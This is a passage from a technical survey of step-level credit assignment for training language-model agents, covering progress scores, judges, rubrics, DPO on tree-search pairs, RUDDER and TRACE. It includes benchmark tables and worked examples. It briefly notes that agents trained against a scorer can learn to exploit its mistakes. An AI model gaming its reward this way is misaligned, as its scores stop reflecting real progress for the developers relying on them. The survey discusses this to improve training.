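The assumption that the model was trained optimally is hard to check for released models. The advantage is also defined by the rewards used in the model's original training, which may differ from what a new task requires.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on BFCLv4-MT (tool calling), WebShop, AgentDojo (general tool use), τ²-bench (customer service) and Who & When (finding errors in the logs of multi-agent systems). On the first four benchmarks, they generated eight attempts per task and used the score to choose one. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B. ThinkPRM-14B is a trained PRM. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most likely next token.

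| How the final attempt is chosen | BFCLv4-MT | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, greedy decoding | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| Average of the eight attempts | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Any success among the eight | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

Progress advantage beat ThinkPRM-14B on all four benchmarks. But a single greedy attempt beat progress advantage on AgentDojo and matched it on BFCLv4-MT, with about an eighth of the compute. The same was true for Gemma4-4B, a smaller model.

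The scores also predicted whether an attempt would succeed. On the airline tasks, for three of the four agents, they separated successes from failures better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as a judge, but on the retail tasks Sonnet was much better for three of the four. On one of the two parts of the Who & When benchmark, picking the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error did nearly as well as a specially trained model.

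Oh and colleagues tested the choice of reference in a controlled experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and used the scores to select one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. When the reference was the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began, they selected a successful attempt for every puzzle. Selection beat random choice by only 4.1 points when they used the more distant base model instead. Anyone planning to use this method therefore has reason to keep the starting checkpoint.

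In a second game, where moves sometimes slip, even the true reference fell far short of perfect selection. Some of that gap is unavoidable because step scores measure the quality of actions, and good actions can still end in failure. For example, an accurate scorer would rate rollout D of the order exchange highly even though it failed.

### Judges and rubrics

A judging model can score steps without any training data from the agent. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL), which uses a language model to evaluate each step of agents that converse in speech and text while using tools.

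Judging every step separately takes a lot of compute. Eight rollouts of 64 steps require 512 calls, many with a long history to process. Using one call per trajectory takes less compute, but the judge's input then includes what happened after each step, so the outcome may influence its scores.

A judge's score for a step also differs from a prediction of the agent's success. In the order exchange, a judge could reasonably give the wrong search a zero, although the search's action value is 0.3. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) adds that a single number often doesn't reflect subtle errors in reasoning or tool use, and proposes written feedback instead.

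Checking a judge against human labels helps, but the labels have to cover the same kind of judgment the judge will make. *ParaAgent* (2026) compares its judge with human labels on 100 trajectories and finds agreement of 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. The judge was assessing final answers, so these results don't establish how well the same model would judge a search halfway through a task.

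Rubrics make the judge's criteria explicit. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each software issue and another to score attempts against it. A rubric can specify which files the agent should edit, what kind of change it should make, and the expected number of steps. The scoring model learns from pairs of attempts in which one passes the tests and the other fails, or in which a judging model prefers the process of one attempt.

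Although the abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, SWE-TRACE scores only complete trajectories during reinforcement learning. With s for the rubric score and m for a constant between 0.5 and 1, the reward is:

- (1 − m) × s if the tests fail
- m + (1 − m) × s if the tests pass

At m = 0.8, failures get a reward between 0 and 0.2 and successes get one between 0.8 and 1, so a good rubric score can't lift a failure above a success. GRPO then gives every step in the trajectory the same advantage. The rubric provides a signal in dead groups, but it doesn't identify which step deserves credit.

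The margin also offers less protection when all the attempts in a group fail, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − m. Two failures with rubric scores of 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a failure and a success would. Small scoring errors can therefore cause large updates on the hardest tasks.

SWE-TRACE scores individual actions when the agent is in use. The agent proposes several actions, the scorer rates the partial trajectory each would create, and the environment executes only the highest-rated one. This avoids running several full attempts, but the scorer was trained on complete trajectories and is used here to rate unfinished ones.

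### Good rankings don't guarantee good training

A scorer that helps in search may still be a poor reward for training. In search, it ranks a few actions from a fixed agent. During training, the agent shifts toward whatever actions the scorer rates highly, so it can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Even perfect scores can favor a detour if developers add them up as rewards. In the order exchange, the action values in rollout A add up to 2.8 (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9). Those in B add up to 3.6, because the wrong search and the return to the order contribute another 0.3 and 0.5. B gets the higher total even though the scores rank the actions correctly in every state. Adding up the advantages instead gives +0.4 for both rollouts.

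Most of the evidence for AgentPRM and all of the evidence for progress advantage concerns ranking or prediction. But Xi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, and report steadier training and higher scores with AgentPRM than with other reward models. iStar and ITPO give more direct evidence that step scores improve training, because both compare agents trained with and without them. For SWE-TRACE, any benefit during training comes from scoring whole trajectories.

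Zhang treats PRMs, judges and log ratios as proxies until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions. Using the same scorer to evaluate the trained agent doesn't calibrate the scorer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap* that training and evaluation signals can share assumptions about what counts as progress, so both can be wrong in the same way.

### Drift and the cost of retraining

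A fixed scorer becomes less accurate as the agent improves, for two reasons. The agent produces histories and actions that were rare or absent in the scorer's training data. The true action values also change, which is a problem for a critic too. In the earlier example, where the agent learns to go back after 90% of wrong searches, the right search's advantage falls from +0.4 to +0.15 and the wrong search's rises from −0.2 to −0.075. A fixed scorer would still rank the two searches correctly, but would overstate the difference between their advantages by a factor of more than two.

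Work by Wang, Wu and colleagues offers some evidence that scoring should develop with the agent. Their method, Self-Guide, has the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. Positive, neutral and negative assessments give rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. Assessments that the model learned offline did not transfer reliably to reinforcement learning, so Self-Guide trains them together with the agent's actions. It adds the assessment rewards only after the first 40 training steps and later phases them out, so that training ends with only the environment's reward.

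With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 86.7% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop. Having the model write the assessments without the step reward raised these figures to 91.4% and 77.3%, and adding the reward raised them to 96.9% and 78.1%. Nearly all of the improvement on WebShop came from the extra reasoning in the assessments. Self-Guide sums the step rewards over the trajectory, so it doesn't give steps separate credit.

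The work needed to retrain a separate scorer depends mainly on its labels. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a cycle of collecting new conversations with the current agent, fitting a new model of step values, and training the agent against that model. Each new version of the agent needs new data and a newly fitted model.

iStar avoids extra environment calls by reusing the rollouts that already train the agent. It still has to run and update a second language model, which takes memory and computation. TD targets can reuse ordinary rollouts in the same way. Sampled continuations are far more expensive to refresh: with 16 from every step of a 64-step rollout, each task takes about 32,000 environment calls every time the scorer is retrained.

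A judge or rubric doesn't estimate the agent's chance of success, so its scores don't go out of date when that chance changes. It can still fail on new kinds of behaviour. A developer can check when any scorer needs retraining or revision by using recent rollouts to repeat the ranking test described for critics.

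## Building step-level preference pairs from search trees

Developers can also train an agent on comparisons between actions, without giving each step a numerical reward. They expand several actions from one state, explore onward from each to estimate how often it leads to success, and pair a better action with a worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the agent to favour the better action in each pair. When the order is open, for example, the right search (action value 0.9) can be paired with the wrong one (0.3).

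### What DPO does to the two probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method for human preferences between two answers to a prompt. For a better action a_w and a worse action a_l in the same state s, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log [π(a_w | s) / π_ref(a_w | s)] − β log [π(a_l | s) / π_ref(a_l | s)] )

The reference model π_ref is usually the agent before this round of training, and a larger β keeps the agent closer to it. Each update raises the better action's probability and lowers the worse one's, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

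In the order exchange, the loss starts at 0.69 because the agent and the reference are identical. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.41 if training raises the probability of the right search from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the probability of the wrong one from 2/3 to 1/2.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can also fall while both probabilities fall. Suppose the right search drops to 0.30, the wrong one drops to 0.40, and the other 0.30 goes to malformed tool calls that end the attempt. The loss falls to 0.51, but the agent's success rate with the order open drops from 50% to 36%. The agent faces the same choice again whenever it goes back, so the new rate solves V = 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 × V. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both probabilities falling in a small language model trained on human preferences. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) links the problem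 to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Step pairs may be especially prone to it, since two search queries can differ by only a word or two.

DPO also ignores the size of the value gap, so a pair with values of 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.3. In theory, the labels could reflect the gap. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO finds the best KL-penalized policy if the higher-valued action wins each comparison with probability σ(Q_w − Q_l), which is only 65% for values of 0.9 and 0.3. In practice, developers always label the higher-valued action as the winner, so DPO keeps strengthening the policy's preference for that action until training stops.

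### How tree search estimates the values

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree in which the nodes are states and the links are actions. In the version that Putta and colleagues use, the agent's language model proposes a fixed number of actions at each new state. The search then moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest score:

score = Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) )

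Q(s, a) is the average reward of earlier rollouts through that action, N counts visits, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. The second term favours actions with few visits, and c sets its weight. At the edge of the tree, the agent continues until the attempt ends with a reward R. The search passes R back to every action on the path, from the last to the first:

Q ← (Q × N + R) / (N + 1), then N ← N + 1

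Here N is the number of visits to that action.

One rollout of each action can rank them in the wrong order, since D searches for the right product and fails, while B searches for the wrong one and succeeds. A preference pair built from these two results would train the agent to search for the wrong product. More tree search can correct the error, but slowly. With c = 1, the tree search would try the wrong product three more times before returning to the right one, even if all three tries failed.

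The table shows how often chance would reverse the preference in a pair, for the two searches and for a closer pair of actions. These rates hold if the current agent generates each continuation independently.

| Rule for forming a pair | Values 0.9 and 0.3: comparisons kept | Kept pairs reversed | Values 0.55 and 0.45: comparisons kept | Kept pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation each, any difference | 66% | 4.5% | 51% | 40% |
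| Five continuations each, any difference | 98% | 0.5% | 77% | 34% |
| Five continuations each, difference above 0.5 | 68% | under 0.01% | 13% | 22% |

A minimum gap therefore helps mainly by discarding close comparisons, though more than a fifth of the close pairs that survive are still reversed.

Tree search also raises a step's average value above the current agent's success rate, because it follows successful continuations more often as it finds them. After the agent makes a wrong product search, an ideal tree search would always go back and find the right product, which would raise the wrong product search's value from 0.3 to 0.9. The right and wrong product searches would then look equally good, although the current agent still fails 70% of the time after the wrong one.

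### Agent Q: search, self-critique and live bookings

Putta and colleagues applied this procedure to web agents in *Agent Q*. Because websites give no reward until the end, they added a critic, a frozen copy of the base language model. It picks the most useful of the proposed actions, removes it from the list and repeats until it has ranked them all. The value used for training combines the search average with a score based on this ranking:

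Q = α × Q_search + (1 − α) × Q_critic

The method pairs two explored actions from the same page whenever their scores differ by at least a set threshold, then trains on the pairs with DPO. Each score combines the rollout result with the critic's rating, so the critic can offset an unlucky rollout. For example, α = 0.5 weights the two equally. If D's right search scores 0 from its rollout and 1 from the critic, and B's wrong search scores the reverse, both get 0.5 and form no pair.

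The first test used WebShop and a model already fine-tuned for agent tasks. The second used Llama 3 70B to book tables on OpenTable, a live restaurant site, and GPT-4V judged whether each attempt succeeded. Figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 31.3 | 67.2 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 40.6 | 71.8 |
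| Agent Q without the critic's scores | – | 75.2 |
| Agent Q | 41.5 | 81.7 |
| Search at use time, no preference training | 48.4 | 84.3 |
| Agent Q plus search at use time | 50.5 | 95.4 |

The paper's text gives 40.6% for whole-trajectory DPO on WebShop, but a figure caption gives 37.5%. The 41.5% for Agent Q is the sum of 40.6% and the reported gain of 0.9 points.

In the best-known result, success on OpenTable rose from 18.6% to 81.7%, but 48.6 of those 63.1 points came from fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts. Replacing trajectory pairs with step pairs added 3.4 points, and the critic's scores added another 6.5. Putta and colleagues suggest that step pairs helped more on OpenTable because its tasks average 13.9 steps, against 6.8 on WebShop. The two tests also used different models and sources of reward, so task length may not be the only reason.

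Search at test time added more than step-level training did. On WebShop, the trained agent nearly always chose the best match on the first page of results, whereas search could explore other pages. Even after Agent Q's training, search added 9 points on WebShop and 13.7 on OpenTable. However, search requires extra actions for every user request and some way to tell whether each rollout succeeded.

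### Pairing whole trajectories or individual steps

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, pair whole trajectories in their method, ETO. They fine-tune an agent on expert demonstrations, let it attempt the same tasks, and use DPO to train it to prefer the expert's trajectory over its own failed one. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 (out of 100) on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks.

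Trajectory pairs have the same credit problem as GRPO. If B is the winner and D the loser, DPO raises the probability of B's wrong search and lowers the probability of D's right one. The only steps that cancel out are those before the two attempts diverge, which are looking up the customer and opening the order.

When Song and colleagues paired individual actions according to the final rewards that followed, the agent's WebShop score fell to 8.3. Lowering the learning rate and raising β brought it back up to 62.8, still below its score before DPO. They suggest that final rewards gave an inaccurate estimate of each action's quality.

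*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPR, a method that follows an expert trajectory and asks the agent for its own action at each step. To score each action, IPR has the fine-tuned agent run five continuations and averages their final rewards. It forms a preference pair when the agent's action scores sufficiently worse than the expert's and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward. The pair contains everything from that step to the end of each attempt, so later steps can still receive the wrong credit.

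IPR reached 71.3 on WebShop and 74.7 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 67.4 and 72.4 for ETO. It took 5.3 hours to train on WebShop, versus 2.5 for ETO. The gain came from combining three losses: DPO on step pairs, DPO on trajectory pairs, and ordinary fine-tuning on the winning trajectories. On a database task, removing the step pairs lowered the score from 61.3 to 58.0, while removing the fine-tuning loss lowered it to 31.7. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the winning trajectory, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee.

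Xiong and colleagues also checked their WebShop pairs against a rule that scores each page by how closely its products match the request. Up to 82% were in the right order. That check used a minimum gap of 0.35, but training used 0.01, so the training pairs may have been less accurate.

### Why many steps make DPO harder

DPO can compare two actions in the same state because the β log Z(s) term in the earlier log-ratio formula is the same for both and cancels. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the terms don't cancel when DPO compares two whole trajectories, because the trajectories pass through different states.

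This is mainly a problem when the environment is unpredictable. If every action has a fixed result and there is no discount, each step's action value already includes the next state's β log Z. The β log Z terms then cancel along each trajectory, except for the one at the start, which both trajectories share. Chance events such as D's timeout prevent this cancellation.

The solution that Shi and colleagues propose, DMPO, penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, instead of changes in its choices at each state. This gives one Z for all states. DMPO also normalizes for length, so that Z cancels between trajectories with different numbers of steps. The resulting loss multiplies the log ratio at step t, counting from zero, by:

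φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

For a four-step trajectory with γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. They depend only on each step's position, so DMPO doesn't identify which step mattered. Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as an approximation, because no loss can exactly optimize the reward in every multi-step environment.

Most of DMPO's gains were small. It scored 70.1 on WebShop against ETO's 69.8, and 72.4 against 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Its benefit was clearest when the losing trajectories were long, repetitive failures. DPO's performance fell quickly as these failures grew longer, while DMPO's held steady.

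### Do offline pairs still compete with online training?

Recent methods mostly change how developers find the pairs. *CausalFlow*, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it, changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a tested correction. *DEPO* (2025) still sorts whole trajectories from a tree search. It leaves a gap between the rewards of good and bad examples and discards the worst attempts.

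In *MCTS-EP*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) alternate between tree search and preference training. They report success rates of 92% on the text version of ALFWorld and 87% on the visual version, and an average reward of 0.81 on WebShop. The ALFWorld text result is close to GiGPO's original 90.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but below the 98.4% that GRAFT later reached. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models and training budgets differ and WebShop's average reward isn't a success rate.

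Older comparisons are even less reliable. Song and colleagues reported that PPO scored 22.1 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, far below ETO's 68.6. A year later, Feng and colleagues reached 80.4% with PPO and a newer model of similar size. The early gap therefore reflects a weak online baseline more than a lasting advantage of offline pairs.

Research on tree search has also moved toward online training. *TreeRL* (2025) notes that earlier work used tree search mainly to generate data and preference pairs, and instead uses it directly in reinforcement learning. Online training is the better default when rollouts are safe and need few resources, because the agent keeps learning from its current mistakes. Offline pairs are more attractive when environment access is limited or a developer wants to inspect the data before training.

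### Choosing pairs and rebuilding the data

The minimum gap should reflect the reward scale and the number of continuations. Xiong and colleagues used 0.5 on ALFWorld, 0.1 on the database task and 0.01 on WebShop. ALFWorld's rewards are 0 or 1, so with five continuations a gap above 0.5 requires at least three more successes. WebShop gives partial rewards, and almost any difference exceeds the 0.01 minimum.

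The number of visits to each action matters as much as the gap between their values. MCTS rarely visits actions that look poor, so their value estimates are especially uncertain. Before forming a pair, a developer can run an equal number of fresh continuations from both actions, using the current agent without tree search. This also removes the overestimation that search adds. The earlier rule of thumb, 2/d² continuations per action for a gap of size d, gives a starting number.

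One tree can produce many overlapping pairs. Five actions at a state make 10 possible pairs, so 14 such states make 140. If one action's value is overestimated by chance, the error can affect all four pairs that include that action. Limiting the number of pairs from each tree keeps a few tasks from dominating the training data. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) allows at most five pairs per task and trains on only 161 pairs. Its first version built the pairs with a shorter prompt than the agent used in practice, and the agent's reward fell. The second version used matching prompts.

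Developers should rebuild the pairs after each training round, because they go out of date just as a critic's values do. In the earlier example, where the agent learns to go back after 90% of wrong searches, the value after a wrong search rises only to 0.675, because the next search can also be wrong. The gap in value between the two searches shrinks from 0.6 to 0.225. But new pairs from the same tasks eventually stop helping. ETO improved for two rounds on WebShop and one on ALFWorld, while IPR peaked after four rounds on WebShop and three on ALFWorld. Both papers attribute the later declines to overfitting. Developers can use held-out tasks to decide when to stop training or add new tasks.

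### When search can't undo an action

Tree search has to restore the environment each time it returns to a branch, and Putta and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible on live websites. A restaurant table may become unavailable between two rollouts, so the same actions can produce different results.

Some actions also have lasting effects. On OpenTable, an attempt succeeded only if the agent clicked the button that completes the reservation, so repeated rollouts could create unwanted bookings. In the order exchange, the agent submits the wrong exchange in 4 of 9 attempts. Running 100 ordinary rollouts on a live shop would submit about 44 wrong exchanges and about 50 successful requests for the same item.

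The safest option is to search in a copy of the shop with its own database, where a reset undoes every exchange. Without such a copy, the search can stop just before the request, and a program can check the selected product. Putta and colleagues suggest using additional safety critics and involving humans in training for sensitive actions such as payments and emails. Human approval can prevent a harmful request, but approving every branch would quickly become impractical.

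## Dividing the final reward among earlier steps

Return decomposition replaces the single reward at the end of an attempt with a reward for each step, so that the step rewards add up to the original. It works from finished attempts, so it doesn't need to restore earlier states and run extra branches from them, as tree search does. The main difficulty is deciding how much of the final reward to assign to each step.

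### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed the idea for games and small simulated environments. They train a network on completed attempts to predict the final reward after every action, using everything that has happened so far. A step's reward is the change in this prediction, g:

reward for step t = g(steps 1 to t) − g(steps 1 to t − 1)

RUDDER sets the prediction before the first step to zero. After the last step, it adds a correction equal to the actual final reward minus the last prediction, so the redistributed rewards always add up to the original reward.

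In the order exchange, an exact predictor would output 0.5 after the customer lookup, 0.5 after the agent opens the order and 0.9 after the right search. It would still output 0.9 when the agent submits the request, because the prediction comes before the shop responds.

| Rollout | Step rewards, in order | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0, +0.4, 0 | +0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0, −0.2, +0.2, +0.4, 0 | +0.1 | 1 |
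| C | 0.5, 0, −0.2, −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5, 0, +0.4, 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The 0.5 for the first step is the value of the starting state, which all attempts share. The searches get the same credit that a perfect critic would give them at λ = 0. D's timeout goes into the correction, so the request gets no blame for it.

If the last message of an attempt confirms the exchange, a network that reads the whole attempt can predict success from that message alone and give no credit to the search that made the exchange possible. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To avoid it, they feed the network the differences between neighbouring steps and have it make a prediction at every step.

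RUDDER uses an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence while updating an internal memory. Its consecutive predictions of the final reward draw on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network that evaluates each state from scratch makes less similar errors, and the differences between those errors become false rewards.

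### What equal totals guarantee

If the step rewards in every attempt add up to the original reward, any agent earns the same average total under both schemes, so the best possible agent is also the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the two schemes return-equivalent. The result holds however badly the predictor divides the reward, because the correction makes up the difference.

This guarantee is weak because the totals match even when every step gets an equal share. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method called IRCR that divides the reward this way. Under IRCR, B's wrong search gets 1/6 and D's right search gets nothing.

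Equal totals also mean that adding up the step rewards and passing the sum to GRPO changes nothing. Training has to give each step its own credit. One of two ways to do this is to credit each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. This is correct on average with any predictor, but it brings back the effect of luck. For example, D's right search gets 0.4 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5.

The other way is to credit each step only with its own reward, which gives D's right search +0.4. This works if the rewards still to come average zero after every action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the average reward for each step is the difference between successive action values:

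E[reward for step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The second term doesn't depend on the action at step t, so it acts as a baseline. The step's own reward therefore ranks the available actions correctly. The proof assumes no discount, attempts that eventually end, and a single reward at the end. The proof also applies to one particular agent, so the predictor goes out of date as the agent learns, as a critic does.

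On three small tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo and TD methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 and raised final scores on 29. It helped most in games where the reward comes long after the actions that earn it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM struggles with very long sequences, which is a concern for language agents with transcripts of 100,000 tokens.

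### Progress estimators for language agents

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language agents. As Zhang describes it, the method trains a neural network to give each intermediate state a progress score pₜ between 0 and 1. A step's credit is the increase in progress, pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The network is tiny compared with a language model, so it adds almost no compute to training.

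These increments add up to the final progress score minus the first one. Their sum equals the final reward only if progress starts at 0 and ends at 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Scoring each state separately can also produce the false rewards that led Arjona-Medina and colleagues to choose an LSTM.

Wang and colleagues tested SPA-RL on WebShop, ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another household simulation. On average, it raised the success rate by 2.5% over the best earlier method. It also raised grounding accuracy, which measures whether the environment can carry out the agent's actions, by 1.9%. These gains are small compared with the differences that software versions and checkpoint selection have produced on ALFWorld.

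*T2SPO* (2026) uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, as its estimator instead of training one. It gives TabPFN examples from the agent's earlier successes and changes them as training continues, while TabPFN stays frozen. The method's overall success on ALFWorld and WebShop was higher than in published GRPO results.

### Rewarding steps that make a known answer likelier

Many training tasks for search agents come with a correct answer. A language model can then measure progress by how easy the answer is to predict from what the agent has found. *CIGPO* (2026) describes an early method of this kind, IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization), which rewards web search queries for their information gain. In its simplest form, the gain is the increase in the probability of the correct answer y*:

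information gain of step t = P(y* | transcript after step t) − P(y* | transcript before step t)

*CIGPO* applies the same principle to agents that choose which passages to read in a fixed set of documents. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which unfinished attempts to continue, so more computation goes to promising ones. It uses the agent being trained to score the answer, so the same transcript can get a different score later in training.

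### How TRACE computes credit

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the starting model instead, which keeps the scores consistent. The calculation has five stages:

1. TRACE divides the transcript after each tool response. The prefix S₀ contains only the question, and Sₖ also contains the first k tool calls and their responses.
2. For each prefix, the frozen model computes the log-probability of the correct answer, as if the agent had to answer at that point. Dividing by the number of tokens in the answer gives an average, ℓₖ.
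3. The remaining gap is dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε. A small constant ε, 0.1 in training, keeps the gap above zero.
4. The value of a prefix is V(Sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ), so it starts at zero and rises as the gap closes.
5. The credit for the next tool call is the change in value, δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁).

Suppose the gap is 4 at the start, then 2, 2 and 1 after three tool calls. The first and third calls each halve the gap and receive log 2, or about 0.69. The second leaves the gap unchanged and receives zero. The total is log 4, or about 1.39.

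Other measures divide the credit differently. The first row below uses the average probability per token and ignores ε.

| Measure of progress | Gap 4 to 2 | Gap 2 to 2 | Gap 2 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in probability | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Increase in log-probability | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| TRACE's log ratio | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

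Probability gives more credit to the last call, and log-probability gives more to the first. The log ratio gives both halvings equal credit, and its total depends only on the first and last gaps because the values in between cancel, or telescope, as they do in a sum of TD errors. If the agent loses progress and then regains it, the negative credit cancels the extra positive credit, so the agent can't raise its total by repeating this cycle. The share of the gap closed does not telescope.

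One-step credit can miss the call that made progress possible. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two:

cₖ = (δₖ + 0.8 δₖ₊₁ + 0.64 δₖ₊₂) / 2.44

Near the end of the attempt, fewer terms remain, so the average divides by a smaller number. In the example, where K = 3, the credits become 0.47, 0.31 and 0.69. The second call now gets credit for the progress that followed it. The total is 1.47 instead of 1.39, so credits from the K-step average no longer telescope exactly. A useless call placed just before a useful one can also earn a reward.

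The last three tool calls also receive a share of the final result, equal to the attempt's GRPO advantage times 1.02, 1.28 and 1.6. This terminal term doesn't telescope either. TRACE then combines the two levels of credit:

advantage of a tool call = GRPO advantage + 0.2 × turn credit

If the example had failed in an evenly split group, the three calls would get −1.11, −1.19 and −1.18 instead of GRPO's −1, because the terminal term outweighs the credit for progress. In a longer failed attempt, an early call with a credit of 0.47 would get −0.91. Even an early call that closed the whole gap of 4 by itself would still get about −0.70. At these settings, TRACE mostly softens the penalty for useful steps in failed attempts. It has more influence in dead groups, where the turn credit alone determines the update.

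### What TRACE added to ordinary training

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require evidence from at least two documents. The agents could search, open a document or find text in it, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows percent accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and the average across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole output.

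| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Four-benchmark average, 4B | Four-benchmark average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.2 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 39.7 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

TRACE's gains, from 7.2 to 35.6 and from 8.4 to 42.6, came mostly from reinforcement learning itself, since GRPO alone accounted for about four fifths of each. TRACE scored 5.6 and 6.2 points higher than GRPO. With the larger model, it beat GSPO by only 2.9 points. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, probably because exact states rarely recur in web research.

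Comparisons with other papers are less useful. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus than TRACE did at the same size.

The ablations support step-level credit more clearly than they support the log ratio. With the smaller model, adding credit based on raw log-probability raised accuracy from 30.0% to 32.4%. Credit based on the share of the gap closed gave 34.6%, and credit based on the log ratio gave 35.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two is weak evidence that the log ratio is better.

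Looking ahead too far lowered accuracy. Moderate values of K gave 34.7% and 35.6%, but the largest value tested gave 28.9%, below GRPO. Putting too much weight on the turn credit also lowered accuracy, to 31.1%. Replacing the frozen starting model with a checkpoint from training step 200 made little difference (36.1%).

Tao and colleagues also added up the credit in each of 830 attempts and found that the totals correlated with success at 0.71 for the log ratio and 0.60 for raw log-probability. Because the log-ratio credits telescope, this test shows only that the answer was easier to predict at the end of successful attempts, not whether the credit went to the right steps.

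Individual transcripts give some evidence on that point. In one, the agent had to find the earlier name of a software company. Five tool calls made little progress, then a reworded search returned the name and earned +5.44. In another, the agent opened a page that named the right venue, and a later search to confirm it earned zero. These figures seem to be raw changes in log-probability, because the paper treats an answer as secured at values above −0.3, and a log-ratio starts at zero, which is already above that threshold. The examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

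### When a likelier answer isn't progress

An answer can become more predictable without the agent getting closer to success. In the order exchange, suppose the scored answer is the right product's number, and the wrong product's page lists the right product under "similar items". The wrong search would then earn positive credit, although its true advantage is −0.2. Going back to the order has a true advantage of +0.2 but would earn no credit, because it reveals nothing new about the product.

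The agent's own text might also raise the answer's probability. If the agent guesses a name and repeats it in its next query, the frozen model may assign that name a higher probability even when the search returns nothing useful. Short answers add another problem. In three of the failed attempts that Tao and colleagues analyse, the correct answer is 1 or 2, and text that merely suggests a small count could raise its probability.

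Negative credit can be misleading too. In one of these attempts, the agent had to count how many of three women had the surname "Bush". It searched an incomplete page for the name, found no match and answered zero, when the correct answer was two. The search received a large negative credit, but searching was reasonable, and the agent's mistake was to treat the missing match as proof that none of the women had that surname.

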